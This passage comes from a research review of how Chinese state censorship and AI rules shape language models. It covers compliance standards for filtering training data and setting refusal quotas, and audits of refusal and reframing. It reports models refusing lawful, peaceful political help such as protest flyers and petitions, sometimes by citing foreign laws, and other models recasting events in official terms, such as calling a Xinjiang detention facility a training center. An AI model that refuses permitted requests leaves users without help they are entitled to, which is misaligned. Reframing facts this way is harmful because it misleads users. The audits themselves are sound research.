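Sincere patriotism is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A model could learn it from people who praise China without instruction from the state. The random nouns and the questions about other countries don't rule it out, because patriotic writing would affect only the answers about China.

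Some results suggest that state media has an effect beyond that of national pride. Training on scripted news shifted Llama 2's answers more than training on ordinary Chinese web text did, so state text can add to whatever private writers contribute. National pride also doesn't explain why models describe North Korea more favourably in Chinese, while friendly coverage in Chinese state media might. And if pride alone produced the gap, models should describe Sweden more favourably in Swedish, which they generally don't. But people may express pride more freely where criticism is dangerous, so comparing countries can't fully separate pride from state influence. The two are also hard to separate in principle, since decades of official media influence what people sincerely believe.

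Translation is a smaller concern. Waight and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both languages, so a judge's preference for text that hadn't been machine-translated would help the Chinese answer in one display and hurt it in the other. The questions are harder to match across the two languages, because the Chinese word for "democratic" also appears in official descriptions of one-party rule. But questions about other countries used the same words, and their results did not lean towards the Chinese answer overall.

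Errors by the judging models are unlikely to explain the gap. Human raters found it without a model's help, and correcting the judge's verdicts with human labels made little difference. In the study of 37 countries, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also gave very similar verdicts on the Claude models' answers.

None of these controls tests whether a model adapts its answer to the likely reader. Post-training rewards answers that people like, and a question in Simplified characters suggests a reader from mainland China. A model might soften its criticism for that reader even if it had learned nothing from state media. Researchers could test this by asking in Chinese while stating that the user lives in Taiwan, or in English while stating that the user lives in Beijing. They could also ask base models, which have had no post-training.

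Waight and colleagues concede that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six. That explanation seems right about the direction of the effect, but the audits don't show how much of the gap comes from state text and how much from patriotism or a model's inference about its reader. The comparison of scripts by Ahmed and colleagues does little to settle this, because so many of its positive results also appeared for random nouns.

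### Refusals that follow another country's law

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports a different test, of whether models will help users criticise a government. The Board is an independent body that Meta funds to review its content decisions. According to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*, the Board used Freedom House rankings to sort countries into restrictive and permissive, and asked models for material such as protest flyers and poems. The restrictive countries were China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia, and the permissive ones were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Taiwan and Chile.

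The Board ran the tests from Australia, outside the reach of the restrictive countries' laws. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that the ten models refused an average of 34% of requests to criticise restrictive governments and 14% of requests to criticise permissive ones. These averages include at least one model built in China, by DeepSeek.

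The averages also hide large differences between models. Each model was asked five times for a protest flyer about each leader. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request about Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand, but wrote every flyer about Donald Trump and King Charles. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused every request about Xi and the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, but wrote every flyer about Turkey's president. With so few attempts, small differences mean little, but a split of five to none is hard to attribute to chance.

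Some refusals came with a legal reason. In nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's refusals about Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning referred to criminal restrictions or lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarch. In one refusal about Xi, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that criticism of government leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China.

This mechanism differs from a tilt learned from censored text. A model that cites a lèse-majesté law has learned a true fact about Thailand, quite possibly from foreign reports that criticise the law. It then applies the law to a user in Australia. Developers train models not to help with crimes, and some models may extend that caution to acts that are illegal only in other countries. The contrast between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also points towards post-training, since two models from the same company and generation probably share much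 of their training text.

The Board says it "cannot determine the causes" of the association between refusals and national law, according to *Chilling Political Dissent*, a commentary from AEI, an American think tank. Suzor, who sits on the Board, goes a little further in *An Export We Don't Want* and infers that the models are "somehow reflecting the speech restrictions" of repressive countries. That would be true whether the cause was training text or misplaced legal caution.

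Caution explains another of the Board's results better than admiration for restrictive governments does. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* quotes the Board's finding that the models were more likely to advise users to support governments that permit free speech and more likely to advise them not to protest against governments that restrict it. A model that had absorbed a state's praise of itself should recommend supporting that state. Advice against protesting in a country that jails protesters could reflect the danger to the user.

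## What Chinese rules require of training data and answers

In the Oversight Board's test, most of the models' answers to a user in Australia were not subject to Thai or Chinese law. Companies that offer chatbots to the public in mainland China are legally required to follow rules on both the training text and the answers. A developer who follows these rules removes some of the same material that censors delete from the internet.

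### The Interim Measures

The main rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. The Measures took effect on 15 August and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The Measures therefore don't apply to someone in Berlin who runs an open-weight Chinese model for private use, but the model may still reflect training its developer did to comply with Chinese rules.

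Article 4 requires services to uphold the "core socialist values" and bars them from generating text that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "false and harmful information". Some of these categories are much broader than what King and colleagues saw censors delete in 2011. Censors mostly left complaints about corrupt officials online then, but a cautious developer could easily decide that a chatbot that repeats them harms the country's image.

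Article 7, which covers training data, requires developers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect copyright, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. It also requires "effective measures" to improve the quality of the data by making it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) notes. The article does not list forbidden subjects or set a test for objectivity.

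The draft that the regulator published for comment in April 2023 was stricter. It required developers to be able to ensure that their data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, according to the translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. No company could guarantee that for billions of web pages. The final text requires "effective measures" instead, which is demanding but possible. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) found the final text generally more tolerant of immature services and more concerned with encouraging innovation.

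When a model produces illegal content, the Measures also require the provider to stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, fix the problem through steps such as further training, and report it to the authorities. The draft set a three-month deadline for retraining, but the final version has none. A filter on the service alone may not satisfy the duty to fix the problem, and retraining puts the restriction into the model's weights.

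Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a law firm analysis, 解 and 赵 (2023) call these two steps the core regulatory requirement for such products. They also report that two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. The operator told developers that the apps lacked the licences they needed in China, though it cited an earlier regulation on synthetic media.

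### From legal duties to percentages

A developer can't test a corpus against a phrase like "harms the country's image" without more detail. Much of that detail comes from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, turned the Measures into checks with pass marks. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft it.

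A companion standard on training data, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), or GB/T 45652, took effect the same day. The "T" in both numbers marks a recommended standard, which isn't binding in itself. But under TC260-003, providers were to assess themselves against its rules and submit the report when they filed, and the introduction to GB/T 45654 lists filing among its uses. A company that ignored the standard would probably struggle to get its service approved.

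The standards list 31 risks in five groups. The first group repeats the political and public-order list from Article 4 almost word for word, and the second covers nine kinds of discrimination. The others concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals such as defamation, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The 29 risks in the first four groups count as "illegal and unhealthy information" in training data. A text can therefore fail for invading someone's privacy as well as for criticising the party.

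Developers must sample each source before collecting from it, and may not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. They must repeat the check on the collected data before using it. A source can be a web domain, a company that supplies data, or an open dataset, and which of these is checked greatly affects what gets excluded. Common Crawl as a whole would probably fall well below 5% for political content, while a single website run by Chinese exiles could easily exceed that limit.

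TC260-003 also barred developers from using information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. Read literally, this would exclude Chinese Wikipedia. The training-data chapter of GB/T 45654 omits the clause, and GB/T 45652 has no equivalent. Developers who follow the newer standards may thus have more freedom to use blocked sites that pass the 5% test, although other laws may still prevent this.

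The standards are less precise about foreign text. Developers who need it must combine it with domestic text in a "reasonable" proportion, but neither standard gives a number. GB/T 45652 applies this requirement to every training batch that contains foreign data. "Foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, which means that much of the uncensored writing in Chinese counts as foreign.

GB/T 45652 also requires several sources for each type of data, such as Chinese text, and each source must supply at least 1% of that type. Taken literally, this would limit a developer to 100 sources of Chinese text. The rule therefore seems workable only if a large collection or a whole category of supplier, rather than each web domain, counts as one source. An earlier draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning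 Data* (2024), contained neither the 1% minimum nor the rule on mixing foreign and domestic text, so the final version is stricter about sources.

### One corpus through the sampling test

Suppose a developer wants to build a Chinese text corpus from four sources. The figures are invented, and "forbidden" stands for any of the 29 risks.

| Invented source | Documents | Forbidden share | Result of the 5% test |
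|---|---|---|---|
| News archive | 2 million | 0.5% | Keep |
| Encyclopedia | 2 million | 1% | Keep |
| Web forum | 6 million | 4.5% | Keep |
| Overseas news site | 1 million | 8% | Drop |

The developer loses the whole overseas site, including its reports on the weather, football and the economy as well as those on protests, even though 920,000 of its documents contain nothing forbidden. The developer keeps the forum, which has 270,000 forbidden documents, compared with 80,000 on the overseas site.

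The remaining corpus has 10 million documents, of which 300,000, or 3%, are forbidden. It must now pass two sampling tests. In the first, people read at least 4,000 random documents, and at least 96% must be clean, so a sample of 4,000 may contain at most 160 forbidden documents. A sample from this corpus should contain about 120 and would almost certainly pass. A corpus with 4% forbidden documents would pass about half the time, and one with 5% only about once in 500 attempts.

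The second test uses software, such as keyword lists and classification models, to check at least 10% of the corpus, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean. If 3% of the documents in a corpus were forbidden, software that recognised every one of them would find about 30,000 in a sample of 1 million. The corpus would fail because the limit is 20,000.

The developer then has to filter the corpus, which the standards require for all training data anyway. Suppose the software recognises and removes two thirds of the forbidden documents, leaving 100,000 in a corpus of 9.8 million, or about 1%. People checking 4,000 documents would find around 41. If the developer used the same program for the filtering and the test, the software would find none, because it would already have removed every document it can recognise. The standards allow this, since they describe classification models as tools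 for both jobs. The human sample is therefore the more independent check, even though its pass mark is lower.

Keyword lists should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. The standards call for at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and public-order risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, and the developer chooses the rest. Keyword matching can't distinguish a call to protest from a historian's account of one, so a developer who relies on it will tend to delete both. GB/T 45652 also requires separate lists or classifiers for each language, so English accounts of a forbidden event aren't exempt.

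The pass marks do little to keep out any single subject. Accounts of the killings around Tiananmen Square must make up far less than 1% of any general web corpus, so a developer could leave them all in and still pass both sampling tests. If a Chinese model's training data lacks such accounts, it is more likely because the developer had to filter all training data, excluded whole sources, or worried about what the model might later write.

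TC260-003 required pass marks of 96% and 98%. The later GB/T 45654 lists them in an appendix "for reference", although GB/T 45652 keeps the same figures in its main evaluation chapter.

### Questions a model must refuse and questions it must answer

The standards test the finished model with three sets of questions, which the developer writes and updates at least once a month.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
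|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model that refused every question could pass the first two tests, because a refusal contains none of the 31 risks. It would fail the third, in which the model may refuse no more than 15 of 300 sampled questions. The third test's questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

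Even a system of censorship has reason to limit refusals, since a chatbot that wouldn't discuss China's history or government would be a poor and embarrassing product. The limit also affects which answers are safe for a developer. If a model refuses to say how China chooses its leaders, the refusal counts toward the 5% limit. If it answers that voters can't remove the party from power, a reviewer may decide that the answer harms the country's image, which counts against the 90% pass mark. An answer in the language of official documents avoids both problems.

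Together, the two limits encourage reframing. The standards push models towards official language without ordering them to repeat it. Under TC260-003, providers were to guide models towards "positive" content, and both versions measure accuracy partly by agreement with "mainstream perception".

The developer still has considerable freedom, because the standards list categories rather than specific questions. It could classify a question about 1989 as history and put it in the bank of questions the model must answer, or classify it as incitement to subvert the state and put it in the bank the model must refuse. If the model refuses, the company doesn't need to find an acceptable answer.

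The refusal limit also does much more to prevent a model from refusing questions across all of Chinese politics than to prevent it from refusing every question on one subject. If a developer spread the answerable questions evenly over the 13 subjects, a model that refused everything about history would refuse about 7.7% and fail. But each subject needs only 20 questions. With 20 on history in a bank of 500, the same model would refuse 4% and usually pass. Comparing chatbots' refusal rates from before and after August 2023 can give some idea of how companies responded.

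The standards also cover post-training. The people who write and label training examples must study the relevant laws and pass an assessment before they start work. They therefore get formal instruction in what the state forbids, in addition to any influence from the censored media they grew up with. At least one reviewer must approve every example meant to make the model safer. If a spot check finds illegal content in a batch of ordinary examples, the developer must discard the whole batch.

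### Filing and enforcement

According to the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a provider files a model through the regulator's provincial office, which passes the application to the national office. Approved services get a number that the regulator publishes. Companies that build an application on someone else's filed model follow a simpler local procedure called registration.

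The numbers have risen quickly. Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) gives the figures up to December 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives those for 2025. The latest are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| End of month | Services filed | Applications registered |
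|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

(The 105 is the total for 2025 minus the 330 registered during that year.) Applications already in use must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. In September and October 2026 alone, the regulator approved 133 new services, so filing is now a routine step for companies. The regulator's notice doesn't give the number of rejected applications or any test scores, so we can't judge from the totals how hard the tests are.

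Companies do much of the assessment themselves. Under TC260's 2024 document, a provider could assess its service in-house or hire an outside firm. The provider had to mark every provision as met, not met or not applicable, and attach evidence. Its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal matters had to sign the report. A company could also report that it met the requirements only partly, if it explained why and described its plans. The Measures separately let the authorities inspect services and require providers to explain the source, size and type of their training data.

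The authorities also run campaigns against particular abuses. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (September 2026) reported that they had removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The regulator said that ByteDance (Doubao), Tencent (Yuanbao), Alibaba (Qwen) and Baidu (Ernie Bot) had tightened their review of training data and answers. Xinhua didn't report what the companies had removed or which sources they had changed. The campaign targeted fabricated news, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to children, and the published examples of penalties involved face-swapping and sexual content. It is therefore weak evidence of stricter political filtering.

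China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) likewise links this year's tougher enforcement to the labelling of AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors. One set of rules, in force since 15 July 2026, covers chatbots that act as companions and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that their training data must comply with core socialist values, which Article 7 of the Interim Measures doesn't explicitly require of data. The rules also ban content that promotes "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. Work assistants and services that answer factual questions are exempt.

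An earlier draft of the companion rules asked for data that also reflected "excellent traditional Chinese culture". According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, companies would find it very hard to turn this into concrete steps. The fines for serious violations run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to US$15,000), or up to twice that if someone's life or health is harmed. These amounts are small for a large technology company, but an order to stop offering the service would cost far more.

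### Text supplied by the state

The state also offers developers text that should pass the tests. Article 6 of the Measures promotes shared platforms for training data and the gradual release of government data. Cowhig (2026), in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, describes one collection, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, which has reached version 4.0. Cowhig presents it as a response to the limits of web archives such as Common Crawl as a source of Chinese text and to the ideologically suspect material in them. Cowhig presumes that the corpus contains books, magazine articles and government documents, which is plausible but doesn't establish how much of it the state wrote.

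A corpus like this would save a developer work because its source is easy to document and it is unlikely to exceed the 5% limit. It could also tilt a model's political views, as the scripted articles did in the earlier invented example. The size of that effect would depend on how much of the corpus developers use and what they mix it with, which companies rarely disclose.

### How closely developers follow the rules

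The rules are public, but outsiders can't repeat the sampling tests on DeepSeek's or Alibaba's training data because the corpora are not public, and the assessment reports go to the regulator. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated both versions of the main standard. In a note on the State Administration for Market Regulation version, it questioned how enforceable that version's stricter measures are. Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly, so they may be unwilling to commit the resources that thorough filtering requires.

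The answer about Tiananmen that DeepSeek's service withdrew suggests that R1's training data included at least some accounts of the massacre. That doesn't prove a violation, since the pass marks allow a small share of forbidden text and R1 came out before the 2025 standards took effect. But it does show that a Chinese model may know about a forbidden subject even if its developer complies with the rules. Companies have a practical reason to concentrate on answers, because users and officials can check those by typing a question but need the company's cooperation to check a corpus.

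## How Chinese chatbots answer questions on sensitive politics

Early audits of Chinese models put the same questions to several chatbots and compared the answers. They mostly found that the Chinese models refused questions that American models answered. Some newer audits have found Chinese models that refuse less often and instead describe events in the government's terms.

### Nine models and 145 questions

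Pan and Xu made the most detailed of the early comparisons. In June 2023 they wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, each asking the model to "tell me about" a person, event, law or organisation. They took the subjects from three sources:

- events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, as King, Pan and Roberts had documented
- Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022
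- Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked one by one before it blocked the whole site

The list is therefore mostly subjects the state is known to censor. A model that refuses 60% of these questions would refuse a much smaller share of all the questions people ask about China.

The four Chinese models were 2023 versions of BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, and a 2025 version of DeepSeek. The American models were 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and an "uncensored" variant of Llama 2, and a 2025 version of GPT-4o. Pan and Xu held 100 separate conversations with each model, asking the questions in a new random order each time, which gives 14,500 answers per model in each language. However, they could not complete 100 conversations with Ernie Bot at each setting and did not test it in English.

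The researchers measured refusals, length and accuracy. A reply counted as a refusal if it was missing, or if it was no longer than 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule agreed with human judgements more than 90% of the time. Length was the number of characters a user would see, excluding any written reasoning. An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to say that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. The accuracy ratings matched human ratings 83% of the time.

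The table gives results for questions in Chinese. The lengths come from Pan and Xu's supplement and exclude refusals. Each is an average over the settings they tried, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Model | Refused | Characters, all 145 questions | Characters, 30 less sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 340 | 420 |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 410 | 590 |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 250 | 320 |
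| ChatGLM | 10% | 450 | 460 |
| Llama 2, uncensored | 2.8% | 330 | 330 |
| Llama 2 | under 2.8% | 320 | 320 |
| GPT-4 | under 2.8% | 390 | 410 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 520 | 550 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 980 | 1,110 |

Even ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused to answer least often, refused more than three times as often as any American model.

The difference in length is less clear. Pan and Xu report that the Chinese models gave shorter answers on average even when refusals are excluded, but much of that gap comes from GPT-4o, which wrote far more than any other model. ChatGLM and DeepSeek wrote longer answers than GPT-4 and both versions of Llama 2. Comparing each model's own answers across sets of questions is more informative. DeepSeek's answers were about 30% shorter over the whole list than on the less sensitive questions, and Ernie Bot's and BaiChuan's were 20 to 25% shorter. The American models'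 answers were at most 12% shorter. Three of the Chinese models therefore seem to have given shorter answers on sensitive subjects when they did not refuse.

The rate of completely inaccurate answers also varied among the Chinese models. DeepSeek's was the highest, at about 22%, and Ernie Bot's was about 18%. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at about 8%, within the American models' range of 6 to 10%. Pan and Xu left Llama out because it sometimes answered Chinese questions in English. BaiChuan's rate was low partly because it often refused to answer. If the percentages include refusals in the total, as they appear to, about a fifth of the answers BaiChuan did give were completely inaccurate.

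### Refutation, avoidance and fabrication

Pan and Xu sort the completely inaccurate answers into three patterns. One is refutation, in which the model disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China indicated he was one, and that everyone should obey the law and safeguard social stability.

Avoidance means leaving out the central facts. Asked about internet censorship in China, one model answered that the government managed the internet in accordance with the law to create "a clean space" for the public. It did not mention the Great Firewall or any other method of censorship.

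In fabrication, the model invents false information. One Chinese model, for example, described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Liu was in prison for calling for an end to one-party rule in China when he won the Nobel Peace Prize.

These examples are consistent with different routes of state influence but don't prove any of them. A model trained on many accounts of Liu would be unlikely to call him Japanese, so the fabricated answer suggests a gap in the training text. But models of that period often invented facts, and Pan and Xu note that hallucination and content filtering can both produce inaccurate answers. The answer about the internet reads like an official statement, a style the model could have learned from state media or from sample answers in post-training.

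How often the chatbots refused to answer depended strongly on the subject. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, including the 1989 protests, followed by ethnic issues such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans, and then protests and independent associations. Religion, sovereignty and freedom of expression came next. It rarely refused questions about historical events, leaders or policies. The order was similar for the other Chinese models.

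### Three checks on other explanations

Pan and Xu suspect that the companies restrict their models to comply with government rules. They ran three checks for other explanations of the results, such as the training text, the market or weaker technology.

The first check compared Chinese and English versions of the same questions. If the training text were the main cause, models should refuse much more often in Chinese, the language whose text the state has shaped most. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found even less difference between languages for DeepSeek, which refused 30.5% of prompts in Chinese and 31.4% in English on subjects such as censorship in China and the persecution of Uyghurs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 4.9% and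 GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

This is good evidence that the language of the question does not explain the refusals. It is weaker evidence about training text, because what a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another, as it did when Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted news. Refusals are also a poor measure of the effect of censored text, which should mostly produce gaps and a favourable tone. Comparing accuracy in the two languages would have been a better test, but Pan and Xu compared only refusals.

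The second check was limited to 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss or whose official account is well known. These include Xi Jinping, the social credit system and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Chinese and American models differed much less in how often they refused these questions. A model that was generally weak or cautious should have done badly on them too, so the result counts against explanations based on technology or the market.

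Pan and Xu's comparison with less sensitive subjects does little to show whether a chatbot is complying with the rules or reflecting censored training text. They searched Baidu for the less sensitive subjects to confirm that information was available, so censors have left text on them for a model to learn from. A model trained on censored text and a model trained to refuse should both do better on these subjects. The choice also involved some judgement, since the Great Famine is classed as less sensitive but the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to it, is not.

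The third check compared models from before and after the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. The tested version of ChatGLM, released before that date, refused 10% of the questions. The three later Chinese models refused 32 to 60%, while the American models' refusal rates hardly changed. This is what one would expect if the Measures made companies stricter, but it rests on a single earlier model. Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower rate. A stronger test would compare versions of the same model from before and after the Measures.

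Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals. Their study is observational and compares models at particular moments. Their checks show that the models' general weakness, the market and the language of the question are unlikely to explain the whole gap, and that compliance with regulation is the most plausible explanation for most of it. The wording of the questions may also matter, since a model might answer a question about "the artist" Ai Weiwei but refuse one about "the pro-democracy activist". Pan and Xu also used an API, a connection for software developers, so users of the public chatbots may have seen different answers.

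A later comparison supports the view that DeepSeek's unusual behaviour is specific to Chinese subjects. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far R1's answers differed from those of a mostly Western group of models. R1 stood out on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects, in all ten categories, but not on 100 questions about American politics. A copy of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not stand out on either set, so the result may not hold everywhere R1 is hosted.

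Chatbots can also refuse harmless questions. DeepSeek refused when Pan and Xu asked it for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suspect it did so because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

### The same request in another country

Any comparison of Chinese and American models is open to doubt because the companies differ in many ways. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by changing one detail of a request and comparing the same model's responses. Their September 2026 study covers four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two small open-weight models.

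An initial comparison between countries was inconclusive. It used 58 requests for help with political wrongdoing, such as rigging an election, and 58 requests for other harmful help of similar severity. The refusal rate for political requests minus the rate for non-political ones was 18.4 percentage points higher for the Chinese models. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four give a difference at least this large, and the difference disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini. This does not contradict Pan and Xu, who asked for information, because American models also have reasons to refuse to help rig an election.

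The main experiment used 216 requests from an imaginary ordinary citizen, all for help with lawful and peaceful activity. They covered 18 policies, such as a new minimum wage or voter identification rules. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The one about the minimum wage, for example, named Guangzhou and Wuhan, then Lyon and Marseille, then the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale. These are the refusal rates in English:

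| Setting of the request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented towns | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models were 62 percentage points more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. Kimi, for instance, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and directed the user to official channels. The requests were otherwise identical, so neither a model's general caution nor the activity itself can explain the gap.

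Why China made such a difference is less clear. Developers may train their models to avoid Chinese politics, or the models may treat political activity as risky wherever the state punishes it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the foreign countries in it were all democracies. Requests set in Vietnam or Russia would help. Caution about repressive states seems to account for some of the gap, since the American models also refused more when the setting was China, by 23 points. The gap for the Chinese models was much larger, at 62 points, so something specific to them probably accounts for the rest.

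### Opinion and mobilisation

Half of the 216 requests asked for help organising other people, through protests, petitions, boycotts, sit-ins, strikes or public meetings. The other half asked for help with research or writing that the user would do alone. Liu and colleagues also varied whether the activity supported or opposed the government's policy. The Chinese models refused at these rates, averaged over the three settings:

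| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Research or writing alone | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organising other people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

The models' refusal rate rose by 27 percentage points on average when a request involved organising people, and by 15 when it involved opposing the government. The models refused to help organise people in support of the government more often than they refused to help one person criticise it. King and colleagues found the same concern with collective action among Chinese censors in 2011.

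Some of the effect may come from a general tendency to refuse requests about organising. Liu and colleagues included 12 non-political requests, such as one about a book drive for a public library, and the Chinese models refused the organising versions of these requests 8 percentage points more often. That gap is much smaller than the 27 points for political requests, so most of the effect seems to be political, although 12 requests are too few to measure this precisely.

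The published rates also imply that the gap in refusals between requests to organise and requests to research or write alone was little or no wider in China than elsewhere. The models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, half of which involved organising. Even if they refused every request to organise, they must also have refused at least 72% of the others, so the gap there was at most 28 points. It averaged 27 points over all three settings, so it must have been almost as large in Lyon or Riverton. Liu and colleagues' theory predicts the widest gap in China, where mobilisation could threaten the Chinese government. Refusals there were so frequent that the gap had little room to grow, but the result still suggests that these models were more likely to refuse requests for help with political organising, whatever the country.

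The American models come closer to the predicted pattern. By the same calculation, they refused about 45% of the requests to organise in China and almost nothing else. The likely reason is that organising could endanger the user, not that the models were built to follow Chinese regulation. The same danger could explain some of the refusals in the Oversight Board's test. A refusal pattern that matches Chinese censors' priorities therefore does not by itself show that a model's developer was following Chinese rules.

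Chinese censors in 2011 left most criticism of policy online, but the Chinese models went further and refused 41.7% of the critical requests that involved no organising. The models probably weren't mistaking these requests for attempts to organise. When Liu and colleagues asked the four models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, the three that completed the task classified 95.2% of these requests as involving no organising. The researchers suggest that companies may refuse too much because the penalty for a forbidden answer would hurt them more than an unnecessary refusal. They also consider general safety training and the training text as possible causes, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

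In the Chinese version of the experiment, organising had almost the same effect, 29 points. The gap between China and other countries shrank by 42 points, to about 20, partly because the models more often deflected by giving heavily qualified help or pointing to official channels without openly declining. Such replies made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as refusals widened the gap again, though not to its size in English. The coding of the Chinese answers was still preliminary, so these figures could change. If they hold, an audit that counts only open refusals will underestimate how often Chinese-speaking users fail to get help.

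### From refusing to reframing

In early 2026, Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) described a similar change. Earlier press reports had mostly described refusals, but this one reported new evidence that models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were promoting views favourable to Beijing.

The most detailed evidence comes from tests of models that can read images. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested seven Chinese and two Western open-weight models. They used 200 photographs of subjects such as Xinjiang, Tibet and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and wrote down beforehand which facts a faithful answer should contain. They asked the models to describe the picture in some tests, and named the subject without showing a picture in others. Claude Opus 4.7 judged all 21,708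 answers, and GPT-5.5 judged them again as a check.

An answer counted as reframing if it promoted the government's account of the subject. One model described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". Another answer called a detention facility in Xinjiang a "vocational skills education and training center". Four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen gave these results:

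| Model | Refused | Reframed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Refusals fell by 4.4 points between the first and last generation, while reframing rose by 28.2. Yang and colleagues describe this as a migration from refusal to reframing, which is only partly right. Most of the additional reframing must have replaced answers that the judges would earlier have classed as neither.

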